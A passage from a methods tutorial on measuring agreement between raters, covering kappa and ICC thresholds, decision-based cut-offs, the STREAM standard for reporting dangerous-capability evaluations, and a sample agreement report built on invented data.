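| Organization | 0.621 | 0.831 | 3 |
| Total | 0.605 | 0.821 | 3 |
| Expression | 0.492 | 0.744 | 5 |
| Content | 0.355 | 0.623 | 8 |
| Creative content | 0.185 | 0.405 | 18 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 | 40 |

For organization, the formula gives 3 × 0.621/(1 + 2 × 0.621) = 0.831, which matches Park and Han's three-reader figure. They calculated that figure with the same formula, so the match doesn't test it. A test would compare the average scores of two separate groups of three readers.

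The independence assumption is doubtful here. The readers had discussed an earlier set of essays after learning which ones AI had written, and then helped write the rubric. They also guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. If all three expected AI essays to be dull, averaging their scores would not remove that bias, and it would count as agreement in the ICC. Mixing AI and student essays also raises the ICC for the total, since the AI essays scored 18 points higher on average.

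The larger numbers in the last column are very rough, because the intervals for creative content and natural phrasing include zero. Adding more readers might not be the right remedy. On natural phrasing, one reader scored every language model higher on average than the students, and another scored every model lower. The average score from 40 such readers might be stable, but it would hide their disagreement about what sounds natural.

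Averaging also doesn't make up for having few documents. The three-reader ICC for the total has an interval from 0.67 to 0.91, which more essays would narrow.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

After calculating an agreement figure, researchers often look up whether it counts as good. The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

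| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch call these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Kappa was 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans. Both values are labelled "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group. R1 and R2's kappa of 0.36 is also "fair", but its bootstrap interval overlaps the ranges of five of the six labels.

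The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from content analysis, where researchers classify texts and draw conclusions directly from the results. In a 1980 book, Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.80 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta's influential 1996 article brought them into computational linguistics. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original wording about 0.67 was "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 Krippendorff considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Based on their own annotation projects, Artstein and Poesio favour 0.80 if there has to be a threshold. But they doubt that one figure can suit every purpose, and note that some useful collections of annotated dialogue reached agreement of only 0.7.

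In automated essay scoring, the usual cut-off is a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Xiong and colleagues attribute this cut-off, and the use of 0.80 as a sign of strong agreement, to a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues' results show how lenient 0.70 can be. With one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human score on only 43.2% of sixth-grade essays, yet its weighted kappa was exactly 0.70. The best prompt reached between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the grade, which counts as strong agreement but is well below the 0.96 between the two human raters.

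### Why the cut-offs don't transfer

A cut-off that suits one set of documents can be too strict or too lenient for another. Because of the prevalence effect, agreement between the equally accurate raters in Shankar and Bangdiwala's simulation would be labelled "almost perfect" on one rubric and "moderate" on another.

The scale and the weights matter just as much. In the earlier weighted kappa example, researchers could call raters A and B's agreement fair with no weights, moderate with linear weights or substantial with quadratic weights.

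Finally, which errors are acceptable depends on how the scores will be used. A benchmark that averages 30 reports per system can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable when deciding whether to publish a single report.

### Setting a threshold from the decision

A better threshold is based on the decision the scores will support. Suppose a research group publishes every report that scores at least 15 out of 20. R1 would publish D2 to D5, while R2 would publish D1, D2, D3 and D5. The decision therefore depends on the rater for two of the six reports, D1 and D4. The group could require two raters to reach the same decision on at least 90% of reports, a threshold that is easier to justify than a kappa of 0.67.

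The group can work out how many raters it needs to pick the better of two reports. The differences between R1's and R2's totals have a standard deviation of 2.04. If both raters make errors of the same size, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, then 2.04 is also the standard deviation of the error when one rater compares two reports. Under these assumptions, if two reports truly differ by two points, a single rater would put them in the right order 84% of the time, and the average of three raters would do so 96% of the time.

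Six documents are too few to make this calculation reliable. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 5.0, so a group that wants the right order 95% of the time might need anywhere from two to 17 raters. The group should score more documents before deciding how many raters to use.

When a rubric is used to find weaknesses, the most relevant figure is how often a second rater confirms a "not met" verdict. R2 confirmed 21 of R1's 37 "not met" verdicts, or 57%. An editor who rewrites a section for every reported weakness might reasonably require 80%. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa approximates this confirmation rate when one verdict is rare. Suppose two raters both pass 940 of 1,000 items, both fail 40, and each fail ten more that the other passes. Each rater confirms 40 of the other's 50 failures, or 80%, and kappa is 0.79.

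Researchers should name the statistic, the threshold and what will happen if agreement falls below it before they see any verdicts. Kumar's plan for crisis reports didn't name the statistic, so it was unclear which AI graders had passed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues, who studied whether edited scientific sentences claimed too much, set a clearer rule. They required average pairwise agreement of at least 0.75 among three annotators for each type of edit, and decided in advance to exclude any type that fell short. Two of the 12 types fell short, with agreement of 0.689 for padding a sentence with extra words and 0.404 for adding explanatory detail. Neither edit was meant to change the sentence's claim.

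The second result is far below the threshold, but the first is close to it. The first result is based on 59 sentences and has a rough 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.77, which includes the threshold of 0.75. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be above the threshold. Fewer raters would pass by luck, but good raters would also fail if the sample were small, so researchers who use this rule have to plan for enough documents.

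### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of its criteria have a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit.

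If people grade the answers, the developer must at least state whether agreement between them was high. Full credit requires a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or Spearman correlation. If there are too few questions for a statistic, the developer must explain this and describe the disagreements in words. The developer should also report any disagreement that could change the conclusion about the model's capabilities.

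A developer who uses an AI grader must at least state whether anyone compared it with human experts or another AI grader. For full credit, the developer must give an agreement statistic and say whether the comparison covered all the answers or only some. A developer who made no comparison can still get full credit by explaining why.

These requirements would make many reports more informative, but they leave two gaps. First, STREAM asks for an interval around the model's test score but not around the agreement figure. Second, it accepts Spearman correlation alone, which can't show that a grader is too strict. One of its model answers reports only an average correlation of about 0.8 between an AI grader and three experts. STREAM also encourages developers to state in advance which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and one of its examples uses a threshold of 60%. With that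 threshold, a grader that marks every answer five points too low could turn a worrying 62% into a reassuring 57% and still correlate perfectly with the experts. Also reporting the mean difference between the grader's scores and the experts' would reveal the problem.

### A minimum report

A report on agreement should allow readers to check the figures and calculate others. At a minimum, it needs:

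- **The procedure.** How many raters there were, how they trained, whether they worked independently, and how the researchers chose the documents.
- **The full cross-table of verdicts.** For yes/no items this is only four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and the agreement on each verdict.
- **Percent agreement and one chance-corrected coefficient.** The report should give the coefficient's full name and any weights, because "kappa" could mean several things.
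- **A measure for document totals, with the mean difference.** A correlation alone is not enough.
- **Intervals based on documents.** The number of documents should appear next to the number of verdicts.
- **Results for each item.** A table of conflicts by item lets readers look for unclear criteria, if there are enough documents.
- **Results with and without outliers.** The report should explain what was wrong with each outlier document.

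For the invented data, such a report could read as follows.

**Procedure.** Two raters, R1 and R2, trained on separate practice documents and then independently scored six AI-written reports on 20 yes/no items of equal weight. Neither rater skipped an item. The figures use their verdicts from before any discussion. One report, D6, stopped after one page.

| | R2 "met" | R2 "not met" |
|---|---|---|
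| R1 "met" | 66 | 17 |
| R1 "not met" | 16 | 21 |

| Measure | All six reports | 95% interval | Without D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 72.5% | 58.5% to 86.5% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.36 | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation of totals | 0.43 | −0.61 to 0.93 | 0 |
| Mean difference in totals, R1 minus R2 | 0.17 points | −2.0 to 2.3 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | −3.8 to 4.2 points | Each limit ±3.7 | −4.4 to 4.4 points |

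The interval for kappa comes from resampling whole reports, and the others come from standard formulas. All of these intervals are rough because there are only six reports.

An attached table lists the conflicts on each item, but six pairs of verdicts per item are too few to show which items need rewriting.

Both raters recognised D6 as a failed report. Their scores give no evidence that they would agree on which of the other five is best, so the research group should not use one rater's total to choose among them.
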